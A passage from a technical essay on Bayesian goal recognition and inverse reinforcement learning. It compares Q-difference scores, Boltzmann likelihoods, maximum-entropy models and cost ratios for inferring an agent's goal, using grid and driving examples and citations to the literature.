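Δ = Σr_t + V(s_T) − V(s₀).

Rewards here are minus the costs, so the Q-difference is

Δ = −(cost so far + cheapest remaining cost − cheapest cost from the start).

In the grid example, this gives −(3 + 3 − 6) = 0 for A, −(3 + 5 − 6) = −2 for B and −(3 + 4 − 5) = −2 for C, as before.

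The first two costs in the brackets add up to the cost of the cheapest plan that begins with the observed moves, which on a map is c(G,O). The last is c(G), the cost of the cheapest plan overall. Liu and colleagues describe their formula as based on Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 paper, but that paper compared c(G,O) with the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't contain the observations. The Q-difference matches the simpler score from 2009, which Masters and Sardina later studied, so it can't separate L, M and R after a step up either.

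In the final step, Ramírez and Geffner put the cost difference through a sigmoid, while Liu and colleagues exponentiate it. When the score is at most zero, the exponential is between one and two times the sigmoid, so the two methods' odds between any two candidates differ by at most a factor of two. For the driver's turn north, the sigmoid with the simpler score gave the airport 64%, and the exponential gives it 73%. The exponential also behaves better if the driver circles the block first, because the wasted minute multiplies the exponential for every destination by the same number and leaves the posteriors unchanged.

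Plan costs handle missing observations better than Q-differences do. A planner fills a gap in the observations with the lowest-cost actions that fit, but the Q-difference adds up only the steps the observer saw. If the observer had looked away while the agent moved right, all three goals would have remained tied, unless the observer worked out the missing move from the agent's new position.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) derives the same sum with the opposite sign and calls it regret. The paper uses regret to learn a reward function from people's choices between two short stretches of behaviour. Its method compares two behaviours under one reward function, whereas a goal recogniser compares several reward functions for one behaviour.

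One of their examples shows why the score has to include state values as well as rewards. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. Another was about to crash but escaped with only a scrape. The second car has the lower total reward so far, because its total already includes the penalty for the scrape. But the first car has gone from a safe position to a terrible one, while the second has gone from a terrible position to a safe one. Including the values of the first and last states correctly makes the second car's driving look better.

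### Discounting makes the route matter

With a discount factor γ below 1, the values between the start and the end no longer cancel completely. Each comes in once multiplied by γ and once with its full weight, so the sum becomes

Δ = Σr_t − (1 − γ)ΣV(s_t) + γV(s_T) − V(s₀),

where the second sum runs over the states between the first and the last. Two routes with the same length and the same endpoints can therefore get different scores.

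In the grid example, a step away from a goal adds two moves to the end of the trip. Discounting reduces the cost of later moves, so if the goal was d moves away before the step, the extra cost is γ^d + γ^(d+1) instead of 2. When the agent turns right at (0,2), B is four moves away and C is three, so with γ = 0.9 the Q-differences are −1.25 for B and −1.39 for C. With β = 1, the posteriors are 65% for A, 19% for B and 16% for C. B and C no longer tie, although the step adds two moves to the trip to either one.

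Suppose instead that the agent goes right first and then up twice. It ends up in the same place after the same number of moves, but it takes the wrong step when B is six moves away and C is five. The Q-differences are −1.01 and −1.12, and the probability of A is only 59%. Without discounting, the order would make no difference.

Knox and colleagues avoid this in the discounted version of their formula by multiplying the term for step t by γ^t, counting from zero. The wrong turn on the third move then counts as 0.81 × 1.25 = 1.01 for B, the same as on the first move. The values between the endpoints cancel again, so the weighted sum equals the total value lost, discounted to the start.

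Liu and colleagues' formula has no such weights. It loses the exact link to plan costs, but it fits the Boltzmann policy better, because an agent's choice at each step depends on the Q-values at that step. The weighted version would also make later mistakes count for less, for no reason related to the agent's goal. With γ = 0.99, a mistake after 100 steps would count at 37% of its size.

### When chance plays a part

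Suppose a driver going to the airport comes to a fork. The road on the right always takes 10 minutes. The road on the left goes over a level crossing and takes 6 minutes if the barrier is up and 21 if it is down. The barrier is up 80% of the time, so the left road takes 9 minutes on average and is the better choice. The driver goes left and finds the barrier down.

The formula with the cancelled values would subtract the 21 minutes the trip took from the 9 minutes it should have taken, giving the airport a score of −12. At β = 1, that score would nearly rule out the airport. The Q-difference, however, is zero because the driver took the road with the higher Q-value. The results differ because Q(s,a) averages over the possible outcomes, while that formula uses the outcome that happened.

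In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) account exactly for the gap between the two. They treat chance as a second player, nature, that picks the next state after each action. The total reward is then the value of the starting state, plus the advantages of the agent's actions, which they call skill, plus a term for each of nature's moves, which they call luck. For the driver, −21 = −9 + 0 − 12, with no loss from skill and 12 minutes of bad luck. The luck terms average out to zero over many trips, but on any one trip they can be much larger than the skill terms.

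An observer should ignore luck when inferring the driver's destination. The barrier is equally likely to be down wherever the driver is going, so a closed barrier is no evidence about the destination. Knox and colleagues make the same correction to regret, because otherwise a good decision with a bad outcome could score worse than a bad decision with a good outcome, which they illustrate with buying a lottery ticket and winning.

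The split into skill and luck also works when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, according to *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The values then depend on everything the agent has seen and done. This makes it harder for an observer to infer the reward function, since an action that looks foolish may have been sensible given what the agent knew.

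### Where the prior belongs

Liu and colleagues publish the last step of their calculation as

P(R | o) = [exp(Δ_R(o)) / Σ exp(Δ_R′(o))] × P(R).

The fraction already adds up to 1 over all the candidates, so multiplying it by the prior afterwards generally gives numbers that no longer add up to 1. With equal priors of one third, the grid example gives 0.262 for A and 0.035 each for B and C, a total of one third.

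Unequal priors cause the same problem. Suppose the observer starts with 80% for C and 10% each for A and B. The published formula gives 0.079 for A, 0.011 for B and 0.085 for C, which add up to 0.175. Bayes' rule puts the prior inside the fraction:

P(R | o) = exp(Δ_R(o))P(R) / Σ exp(Δ_R′(o))P(R′).

This gives 45% for A, 6% for B and 49% for C. Dividing the published numbers by their total gives the same result, so the mistake is easy to fix. The mistake doesn't affect the order of the candidates or the odds between them.

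The misplaced prior matters to anyone who uses the numbers as probabilities. With three candidates and equal priors, the published formula can never give any of them more than one third, so an alarm set to go off at 50% would never go off. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) and *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeat the formula in this form. Ramírez and Geffner had the prior in the right place in 2011. The error doesn't affect the goal probabilities that Liu and colleagues and Lewis and Miller report in their experiments, because both teams calculated those with separate recognition methods based on path costs.

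### Units of reward and the missing β

The published formula also has no β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1 in whatever units the rewards use. Converting the driver's rewards to seconds therefore lowers the hospital's probability from 27% to almost zero.

Knox and colleagues also leave out β, but with good reason, since their program learns the reward function from data and can scale the rewards to fit how consistently people choose. In goal recognition, the candidate reward functions are fixed in advance, so nothing corrects a badly chosen scale.

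Rewards for reaching the goal make the scale of Q-differences harder to judge. Liu and colleagues give the agent 10,000 for arriving, −1 for a straight move and −√2 for a diagonal one. Without discounting, the 10,000 has no effect on the Q-difference, but with discounting it makes the difference larger for every detour.

Lewis and Miller use γ = 0.99 and a reward of 100 for arriving. With these numbers, the step to the right in the grid example would cost about 4 for B instead of 2, and the odds of A against B would be nearly 50 to 1. With a reward of 10,000 and the same γ, the step would cost about 195, and the odds would be an 85-digit number to 1. Increasing the reward alone would therefore make a single wrong step count as near-certain proof against B.

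The problem is worse if the candidates' reward functions use different scales. Suppose the reward function for C gives −10 per move, while those for A and B still give −1. An agent going to C would have the same best routes as before, but the Q-difference for C would be −20 instead of −2, and C's posterior would fall from 11% to about two in a billion. The different scales in effect give each candidate its own β. Lewis and Miller had this problem while training their system, where Q-functions with large values skewed the probabilities.

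A difference in reward scale can be meaningful. People presumably take more care over the route to a hospital in an emergency than over the route to a café, and a larger reward can represent that. The scale is then an assumption about how rarely the agent makes mistakes, so the observer should choose it deliberately.

One solution is to restore β and fit it to data. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) multiplies a known reward function by a range of constants and keeps the constant that best predicts people's choices. The goal-inference model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) estimates β from the agent's behaviour, so it can handle both efficient and erratic agents.

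Liu and colleagues also mention dividing costs instead of subtracting them. The score is the lowest cost of reaching the goal divided by the lowest cost of reaching it given the observed moves. In the grid example, this is 6/6 for A, 6/8 for B and 5/7 for C, which gives 41%, 30% and 29% after normalising. Changing the units doesn't affect the ratio. But the ratio stops making sense once rewards can be positive, and the observer still can't specify how careful the agent is.

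### Continuous actions

Computing the Q-difference requires finding the largest Q-value in each state. A program can check every action if there are only four, but a robot that can move in any direction at any speed has infinitely many actions, and finding the best one is usually impractical.

Lewis and Miller get round this with actor-critic learning, which trains two neural networks together for each candidate reward function. The actor is a policy that picks actions, and the critic estimates their Q-values. For each observed step, the program draws an action a* from the actor and uses its Q-value in place of the maximum:

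Δ_R(o) = Σ [Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,a*)].

As Lewis and Miller point out, this is only an approximation even after training has finished, because the actor picks its actions partly at random. The observed action can therefore have a higher Q-value than a*, which makes the term positive. A score of zero no longer means the behaviour was optimal, and running the calculation twice can give different answers.

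The errors also favour candidates whose actors are more erratic. Suppose one candidate's actor picks actions whose Q-values average 0.3 below the best, while another's is nearly perfect. After 20 steps, the errors give the first candidate a lead of about 6, which at β = 1 multiplies its odds against the second by about 400. An observer could reduce this bias by sampling many actions in each state and keeping the highest Q-value, though errors in the critic's estimates would remain.

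*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) trains a policy for each goal and compares goals by the distance between what the agent did and what each policy would have done, rather than by Q-differences. It gives goals with smaller distances a higher probability. This needs no maximum, and it can work even if the observer sees the agent's states but not its actions. However, measuring distance from a single policy can penalise an agent for taking a different route that is just as good. If two roads to the airport both take 10 minutes and the trained policy always takes the northern one, a driver on the southern road will look less like someone going to the airport. With accurate Q-values, the Q-difference would be zero for both roads.

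## Is the exponential of a Q-difference a proper likelihood?

For each candidate reward function, the likelihoods of all the actions the agent could take must add up to 1, because the agent has to take one of them. The exponentials of the Q-differences don't add up to 1. Liu and colleagues divide by a sum over the candidates, which normalizes the posterior but not the likelihoods over actions.

In the grid example, the agent starts at (0,0) and is going to A at (3,3), B at (−3,3) or C at (0,5). The table shows the exponential of the Q-difference for each possible first move, with β = 1.

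| Goal | Up | Right | Left | Down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.27 |
| C | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.41 |

An agent going to A can start with up or right and lose nothing, so both moves score 1. An agent going to C has only one best move. Dividing each score by the sum of its row gives the Boltzmann policy, whose logarithm is

log P(a | s, R) = β(Q(s,a) − V(s)) − log Σ exp(β(Q(s,a′) − V(s))),

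with the sum running over the available actions a′. The first term is one step of the Q-difference, multiplied by β. The second is the logarithm of the row sum, or normaliser, which the Q-difference leaves out. The normaliser is roughly a count of the good actions. It is never less than 1 or more than the number of actions, and as β grows it approaches the number of actions that tie for best.

Leaving out the normaliser matters here because it differs between candidates. It is 2.27 for A and B and 1.41 for C, so the first and second moves up each have probability 0.44 under A and B and 0.71 under C. The turn right that follows has probability 0.44 under A, 0.06 under B and 0.10 under C. With equal priors, the posteriors are as follows.

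| Observed moves | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | Q-difference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| | Boltzmann policy | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.566 |
| Up, up, right | Q-difference | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| | Boltzmann policy | 0.586 | 0.079 | 0.334 |

After two moves up, C is correctly the most likely goal under the policy. After the turn to the right, A is the most likely under both scores. But the odds of A against C are 7.4 to 1 under the Q-difference and less than 2 to 1 under the policy, because under the policy the two moves up are still evidence for C. The odds of A against B are 7.4 to 1 under both, because those two goals have the same normaliser in every state the agent visited.

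### A reward function that fits every behaviour

The missing normaliser distorts the inference most when a candidate reward function favours no action over any other. Suppose the observer adds a fourth candidate that gives zero reward for every step. All actions are then equally good under it, so the Q-difference is zero whatever the agent does, and no behaviour can lower this candidate's score.

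After up, up and right, the Q-difference gives A and the constant reward a probability of 44% each, and B and C 6% each. A and the constant reward stay tied if the agent continues to A by a shortest route, but if it wanders, the constant reward becomes the most probable.

Under the constant reward, the Boltzmann policy gives each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, so the likelihood of the three observed moves is 1/64. The posteriors are 53% for A, 30% for C, 10% for the constant reward and 7% for B. If the agent then goes right twice more and up once, arriving at A, the odds of A against the constant reward rise to 48 to 1. The odds favor A because it concentrates probability on a few routes, while the constant reward spreads it over all of them.

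The candidate reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning usually include constant ones. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, so a program that only looked for the highest Q-difference could return that reward.

A short list of hypotheses can also include a nearly indifferent agent. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an observer that watches a robot and a piece of cheese move around a kitchen. In some of the observer's 30 hypotheses, the robot has no destination and doesn't care what happens to the cheese, so its only reward is a small cost for moving. The observer uses the Boltzmann policy with β = 2 and updates all the hypotheses after each action. If it used Q-differences instead, each move would count against these hypotheses only by the small cost of moving, and the observer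 would find them very hard to rule out.

### Two influential definitions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use a proper likelihood to model how people infer goals. They assume that an agent in a maze either stays put or moves in one of eight directions, with probabilities given by a softmax of the nine actions' expected values. The softmax, also called a Boltzmann distribution, includes a normaliser that makes these probabilities sum to one.

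In their earlier paper *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe write out the formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). They calculate Q on the assumption that the agent will keep following the same error-prone policy afterwards, rather than act optimally.

This can change which action looks best. Suppose the back roads to the airport take 10 minutes but have five junctions where a wrong turn adds 1.3 minutes, and the motorway takes 11 minutes with no junctions. By the ordinary Q-values, the back roads are better by a minute. At β = 1, however, a driver would take each wrong turn 21% of the time and lose about 1.4 minutes on average, so the motorway would be quicker for them. An observer who uses ordinary Q-values assumes that the driver makes mistakes but plans as if all their later choices will be perfect.

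The second definition comes from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which proposed inferring a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. The observer chooses a prior to suit the problem, such as one that favours values near zero if most states probably have no reward. A program then takes a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the current function and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the changed function's posterior to the current one's. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell.

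In their 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir give one observed action the likelihood exp(αQ(s,a))/Z, where Z is a normaliser and α plays the part of β. For a Boltzmann policy, Z has to be the sum of exp(αQ(s,a′)) over the available actions, which changes with the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir don't write out this sum, and they treat Z as independent of the reward. They call it a constant, merge it with the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1, and note that their program needs only ratios, in which constants cancel. In their proof that the random walk converges quickly, they drop Z and keep only α times the sum of the Q-values.

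Neither the exponential of a Q-difference nor that of a raw Q-value is a proper likelihood, but using the raw Q-value has worse consequences because it doesn't subtract the state value. In the grid example, the Q-values for up, up and right add up to −15 for A, −17 for B and −14 for C. With β = 1, exponentiating these sums and normalizing gives C 71%, A 26% and B 4%. C comes first largely because it is closer to the start, and the agent's turn away from it hardly affects the result. A constant reward of zero, with a sum of 0, would get more than a million times the weight of C.

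Adding the same amount to the reward in every state also changes the unnormalised score, although it doesn't change how the agent should behave. With γ = 0.9, an extra 0.1 everywhere raises every Q-value by 1. Over 20 observed actions with α = 1, this multiplies the score by e^20, or about 485 million.

Later researchers have generally read the 2007 formula as if it had the right normaliser. Ziebart and colleagues describe it as normalising over the actions in each state. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the sum over actions and credit the formula to Ramachandran and Amir. They correctly omit the state-transition probabilities, which are the same under every reward function.

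### What happens when a robot ignores the normaliser

Hoegerman and Losey, in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, compare ways of handling the normaliser when a robot learns from a person's demonstrations. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the sum becomes an integral over every demonstration the person could have given. Some methods ignore the integral, some estimate it from random samples, and others replace it with the largest value of the integrand. The exponential of a Q-difference makes the same kind of replacement, since it divides exp(βQ) by exp(βV), the largest term in the sum.

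In the paper's simplest example, a robot must learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally (angle s = 0) or vertically (s = π/2). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants it horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if the person wants it vertical. If the person demonstrates a perfectly horizontal cup, then with β = 1 and equal priors, computing the normaliser exactly gives a 95% probability that the person wants it horizontal. Replacing the normaliser with the exponential of the largest reward gives 83%. Ignoring the normaliser gives 3%, so the robot would conclude that the person wants the cup vertical. This happens because the horizontal reward function assigns a lower reward than the vertical one to every angle, including 0.

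Hoegerman and Losey prove that a robot can safely ignore the normaliser only if it is the same for all reward functions. They also prove that using the largest value in its place becomes exact as β grows, so doing this introduces little error in a program that assumes a nearly perfect agent. But the proof assumes a single best option, and the grid has ties. After two moves up, the policy's posterior for C rises towards two thirds as β increases, because an agent going to A or B always has two best moves and one going to C has one. The Q-difference gives C a posterior of one third for every β.

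Ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors in all three simulated robot tasks, each with 100 simulated people. The most accurate method was one that Hoegerman and Losey adapted from statistics. For each proposed change of reward function, the program simulates a demonstration from an agent with the new function, then compares the old and new functions on both the real and simulated demonstrations. The ratio of the two unknown integrals appears in the first comparison and its inverse in the second, so they cancel when the program combines the comparisons. In the cup example, this method took 20% longer than the sampling and largest-value methods for the same number of steps.

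### Soft values

An observer can also keep the form of the Q-difference and change what it subtracts. The scores don't add up to 1 because exp(βV(s)) is only the largest term in the sum over actions. The soft value includes the other terms:

Ṽ(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)).

Then exp(β(Q(s,a) − Ṽ(s))) is the Boltzmann policy, so it sums to 1 over the actions. For an agent at (0,0) going to A, with β = 1, the ordinary value is −6 and the soft value is −5.18. The soft value is higher because several actions contribute to it. Moving up has a Q-value of −6, so its probability is exp(−6 + 5.18) = 0.44, as before.

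So far this only rewrites the policy. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also uses soft values to calculate the Q-values themselves. In the rule Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV(s′), the soft value of the next state replaces the ordinary one. Every later choice then contributes to the score, as well as the observed one.

Ziebart and colleagues derived this model differently. They looked for a distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of each type of road and turn. Many distributions do, so they chose the one with the most entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. The result is a Boltzmann distribution over entire routes, with each route's total reward as its score. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original derivation heuristic and give a more general one.

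The normaliser is now a sum over every possible route, far too many to list. A program can still calculate it by working backwards from the destination. It finds a total for each state by adding up the totals of the states one move away, each multiplied by the exponential of the reward for the move. The logarithm of this total, divided by β, is the soft value. Without discounting, and if moves have certain effects, the soft values between the start and the end of the observed moves cancel, just as ordinary values do, and leave

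log P(o | R) = β(Σr_t + Ṽ(s_T) − Ṽ(s₀)).

The exponential of the cost difference from the previous section is an exact likelihood when soft values replace the hard ones. It equals the share of the total weight that belongs to routes beginning with the observed moves. Ramírez and Geffner approximated a sum of this kind by its largest term, the weight of the cheapest plan.

The soft version can change the posterior substantially. The table shows the posteriors after the moves up, up and right, with β = 2 and an unbounded grid.

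| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-difference | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Boltzmann policy | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Maximum entropy | 70% | 3% | 27% |

C gains most because the agent has only one shortest route to C before it turns right, but four afterwards. The maximum-entropy model counts all four, along with many longer routes, so it gives an agent going to C a 7% chance of turning right at that point, compared with less than 2% under the Boltzmann policy.

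With β = 1, the maximum-entropy model is undefined on this grid. Each extra move multiplies the number of routes by about four but the weight of each route by only 0.37, so the total weight of all routes is infinite. The total is finite only if β is above log 4, or about 1.39. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum can diverge even when every step has a cost. For the taxi data, they considered a smaller set of reasonably good routes, which also made the calculation faster.

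### Choosing a route or choosing each turn

The Boltzmann policy and the maximum-entropy model are both proper likelihoods, but they describe different agents. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places. At the first fork, one road goes straight to the destination and the other leads to a second fork, where the remaining two routes separate. A driver who follows the Boltzmann policy takes the direct road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

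On the return trip the forks come in a different order, so the policy's probabilities can change even though the roads are the same. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw, and it probably is for people who know the city and choose a route before setting off. The policy may better describe someone who decides at each junction. On the Pittsburgh taxi routes, the average log-probability was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the action-by-action model, so the maximum-entropy model made a typical route almost three times as probable.

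The 2008 version has a weakness of its own when outcomes are uncertain. It averages the exponentials of the outcomes, so a good outcome dominates. Suppose the barrier at the level crossing is up only half the time, so that the left road takes 6 or 21 minutes and the right road always takes 10. The left road averages 13.5 minutes, but with β = 1 the model treats it as if it took 6.7 minutes, which describes a driver who counts on the barrier being up. Ziebart and colleagues present the formula as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour.

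Later versions average the soft values, which avoids this. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) uses these soft values to model an observer. The posterior for each goal is proportional to its prior times exp(Ṽ(s_T) − Ṽ(s₀)). The rewards collected so far cancel because a given move earns the same reward whatever the goal. The soft values include a parameter α, equal to 1/β, for how inefficient the observer expects the agent to be, but the exponent isn't divided by α, so the formula is exact only if α is 1. It also requires deterministic moves and no discounting to be exact.

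### When the shortcut is good enough

The Q-difference gives the right odds between two candidates if their normalisers are equal in the states the agent visits, as they are for A and B. The normalisers are roughly equal when both candidates leave the agent about the same number of good actions, as destinations in similar directions on a road map often do. That number differs between a goal at the end of a corridor and a goal across an open square, and between a specific goal and a constant reward.

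An observer who only wants to rank the candidates can tolerate more error, but large enough errors can still change the ranking. With four actions, the logarithm of the normaliser is always between 0 and 1.39, so leaving out the normaliser for n steps changes the log-odds between two candidates by at most 1.39n. A lead larger than that can't be reversed, but a smaller one can. Suppose all three goals on the grid were twice as far away, and the agent went up four times and then right. With β = 1, the Q-difference would favour A over C by 7.4 to 1, while the Boltzmann policy would favour C by about 3 to 2, because the four moves up are stronger evidence for C than the move right is against it.

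Leaving out the normaliser saves almost no work if the observer has a table of Q-values. Finding the largest Q-value in a state already means looking at every action, and adding up the exponentials takes hardly any longer, so there is no good reason to omit the normaliser here. Leaving it out does save work if the costs come from a planner. Without discounting, the Q-difference needs only two costs per candidate, one from the start and one from the agent's current position. The normaliser also needs the cost from every place the agent could have moved to at each step, which can mean 40 costs per candidate after ten steps with four actions each. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, which a program may be unable to compute even if it can find the best action.

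Solving the planning problem for every candidate reward function still takes the most computation. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, call doing this in advance "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems. Ramachandran and Amir's random walk has the same difficulty, because the optimal policy can change whenever the reward does. Bajgar and colleagues avoid it by searching over Q-values and calculating the rewards from them. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state, which takes one step to calculate, and the Boltzmann likelihood depends only on the Q-values.

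## What does the observer conclude when behaviour fits no candidate well?

Even with a proper likelihood, Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose a driver's route has a probability of 0.9 under one destination and 0.3 under another. With equal priors, the posteriors are 75% and 25%. They would be the same if the probabilities were 9 in a billion and 3 in a billion, although neither destination would then explain the route at all well. The low likelihoods show the poor fit, but the observer loses that information when dividing them by their sum.

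### A long detour can leave no trace

With exponential scores, the driver's loop around the block left the posteriors unchanged because it added the same plan cost for every destination. This holds for a detour of any length, so if the driver circles the block for an hour and then turns north, the airport's posterior is still 73%.

The same cancellation lets an observer rank destinations on a map using only the agent's starting point and current location. Masters and Sardina proved this in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) and tested it on 990 problems set in video-game landscapes and connected rooms. The ranking always agreed with that of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method. It was also much faster. In the room layouts, when the agent took a suboptimal route and the observer had seen the first fifth of it, the new method averaged 3.2 seconds per problem, compared with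 30.9 seconds for the older one.

However, for suboptimal routes through the rooms, the probabilities matched the original method's in only 24% to 37% of problems. They differ because the sigmoid curve flattens out for negative cost differences. In the grid example, after the moves up, up and right, the cost differences are 0 for A and 2 for B and C. Leaving out the three moves already made changes them to −3, −1 and −1. With β = 1, this lowers the sigmoid's probability for A from 68% to 39%, while the exponential gives 79% in both cases. Masters and Sardina later adopted the exponential, and *Expecting the unexpected* (2021) reports that the two methods then give identical probabilities as well as identical rankings.

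Ignoring the route is often an advantage in surveillance, because errands such as buying a newspaper or queuing for coffee are weak evidence of which gate a traveller is going to.

The same property is a drawback if the observer wants to know whether any candidate explains the behaviour. A guard, for example, would probably want to know that a traveller had circled the terminal for an hour. To detect this, the observer also needs the distance walked so far and a score in which that distance doesn't cancel.

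The theorem also requires each action to have the same cost under every candidate, as it does when the candidates differ only in destination. If one candidate reward function described a traveller who enjoys looking at shops, an hour of wandering would be strong evidence for it. The route also matters if rewards are discounted. Under the Boltzmann policy, the cancellation is only approximate, because the agent may loop through places where the number of good moves differs between candidates.

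### Why loops can raise confidence

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that the standard formulas can make an observer more sure of an agent's goal as the agent behaves more erratically. In its example, an agent on an 11 by 11 grid with three goals sets off on an optimal path towards goal 1, stops making progress at a certain square, and walks in loops that keep returning to that square.

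With the sigmoid and β = 0.1, goal 1 has a probability of 42.0% when the agent first reaches the square. This rises to 46.6% on the second visit, 47.9% on the third and 48.2% on the tenth. With β = 1, it rises from 96.9% to 98.4%. The observer becomes more certain that the agent is going to goal 1, even though each loop makes the agent's behaviour fit that goal less well.

The cause is the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator, 1 + exp(βΔ). When a goal fits perfectly, Δ is zero, the exponential is 1, and the extra 1 halves the score. When a goal fits badly, the exponential is large and the extra 1 makes almost no difference. The extra 1 therefore lowers the leading goal's score by a larger proportion than the others'. Each loop increases Δ for every goal, until the extra 1 is negligible for all of them and this difference disappears. With the exponential score, which has no extra 1, goal 1 gets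 the same 48.2% on every visit.

Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever the extra cost is the same for every goal. They assume the comparison cost is fixed, so their proof doesn't cover the driver's first loop around the block. That loop changes the plan used for comparison, which lowers the airport's share from 78% to 69%. A second loop raises the share to 71%, and further loops bring it towards 73%.

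The effect is limited because the handicap never exceeds a factor of two, and replacing the sigmoid with the exponential removes it. But with the exponential, the observer's confidence stays constant during the loops, when it should fall.

### A verdict that keeps reversing

On the second test path, the agent reaches the same square on its way to goal 1, then veers off and changes direction several times. With the sigmoid and β = 1, the observer gives goal 3 a probability of 98% at one point. About six steps later, it gives goal 1 a probability of 99.5%, and the odds between the two goals have changed by a factor of roughly 27 million.

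Such a large change is possible because the score depends on where the agent is and hardly at all on how it got there. A step directly away from one goal and towards another adds its cost to one side of the comparison and subtracts it from the other. At β = 1, a single straight step can therefore multiply the odds by e², or about 7, and a diagonal step by about 17. When the agent turns back, its return steps cancel the earlier evidence for goal 3.

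If the observer's model were correct, a goal that had become very probable would seldom become very improbable later. A goal with a probability of 98% would be the wrong one about 2% of the time, so its probability could later fall to almost zero in at most about 2% of such cases. One such reversal is a reason to doubt the model, and several are a strong reason. Detecting reversals requires a record of earlier posteriors, so a program that reports only the latest one will miss them.

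The agent may also have changed goals. Masters and Vered list a fixed goal among the field's default assumptions, but a sensible agent that switched goals twice could equally have produced the zigzag.

### Why ratios favour distant goals

Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016), in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, score each goal by a cost ratio instead of a cost difference. The ratio is the lowest cost of reaching the goal divided by the lowest cost of reaching it given the path so far. They use the ratio because a small relative error on a long trip can be a large absolute one, so differences may mislead an observer when the goals are at very different distances.

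The ratio and the cost difference were compared on 12 routes through a simulated three-dimensional building, with an efficient route and a detour to each of six goals. The ratio converged on the right goal sooner, ranked it higher on average, and put it first more often. All three measures depend only on the order of the goals, so a better choice of β would not have improved the cost difference's results. Twelve routes is a small sample, but the results show that the ratio isn't simply a mistake.

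The ratio method does badly when the agent wastes a lot of effort. Suppose the driver turns east at the junction, which is the best route to the hospital and the station but adds four minutes to the airport trip. The ratios are 8/8 for the hospital, 7/7 for the station and 10/14 for the airport, which give probabilities of 37%, 37% and 26%. If the driver then circles a block for 20 minutes, the ratios become 8/28, 7/27 and 10/34, and the probabilities become 34%, 31% and 35%. The airport is now the most probable destination, although it is the only one for which turning east was a detour.

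When the amount of waste, W, is large, each ratio is close to the cost of the direct trip divided by W. After normalising, the shares approach the proportions of the direct trips. Here those trips take 10, 8 and 7 minutes, so the shares approach 40%, 32% and 28%. The observer therefore ranks the destinations by distance, with the most distant first. In the grid test, two loops at the starting point raised goal 1, the most distant, from 33% to 37% before the agent had made progress towards any goal.

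The ratio also gives fairly even probabilities when the agent behaves well. Goal 1 gets only 45% when the agent is on an optimal path to it. Masters and Sardina note that a method by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, designed for false and missing observations, has the opposite bias. It penalises distant goals when the agent's path is erratic, because an optimal path to a distant goal contains more steps that the observer never saw.

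### Letting β fall as the behaviour gets worse

The ratio is more useful before the observer normalises it, because it then measures how well each goal fits in absolute terms. Masters and Sardina take the highest ratio among all the goals and call it the rationality measure:

RM = max over g of c(g) / c(g,O),

where c(g) is the lowest cost of reaching g and c(g,O) is the lowest cost given the observations. It equals 1 if at least one goal explains the behaviour perfectly, and falls only when the behaviour is wasteful for all of them.

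One example is a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful for the eggs and the soup but useful for the boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is no use for any of the three. A cook who gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup is wasting effort whichever dish is the goal, even though each action would suit one of them.

Masters and Sardina then use this measure to set the rationality parameter. The probability of a goal is proportional to exp(−βΔ), with

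β = RM^k.

The exponent k, which is set to 2, controls how quickly confidence drops. An agent that acts optimally for some goal has β = 1. As an agent's behaviour becomes more wasteful for every goal, β approaches zero and the goals' probabilities even out.

In the looping test, the probability of goal 1 starts at 98.4%. It falls to 57.5% on the second visit to the square, 43.0% on the third and 33.8% on the tenth, by which time β is only 0.005. The fall is steep because each loop is about one and a half times as long as the direct trip to goal 1. The table shows the most probable goal at five successive points on the zigzag path.

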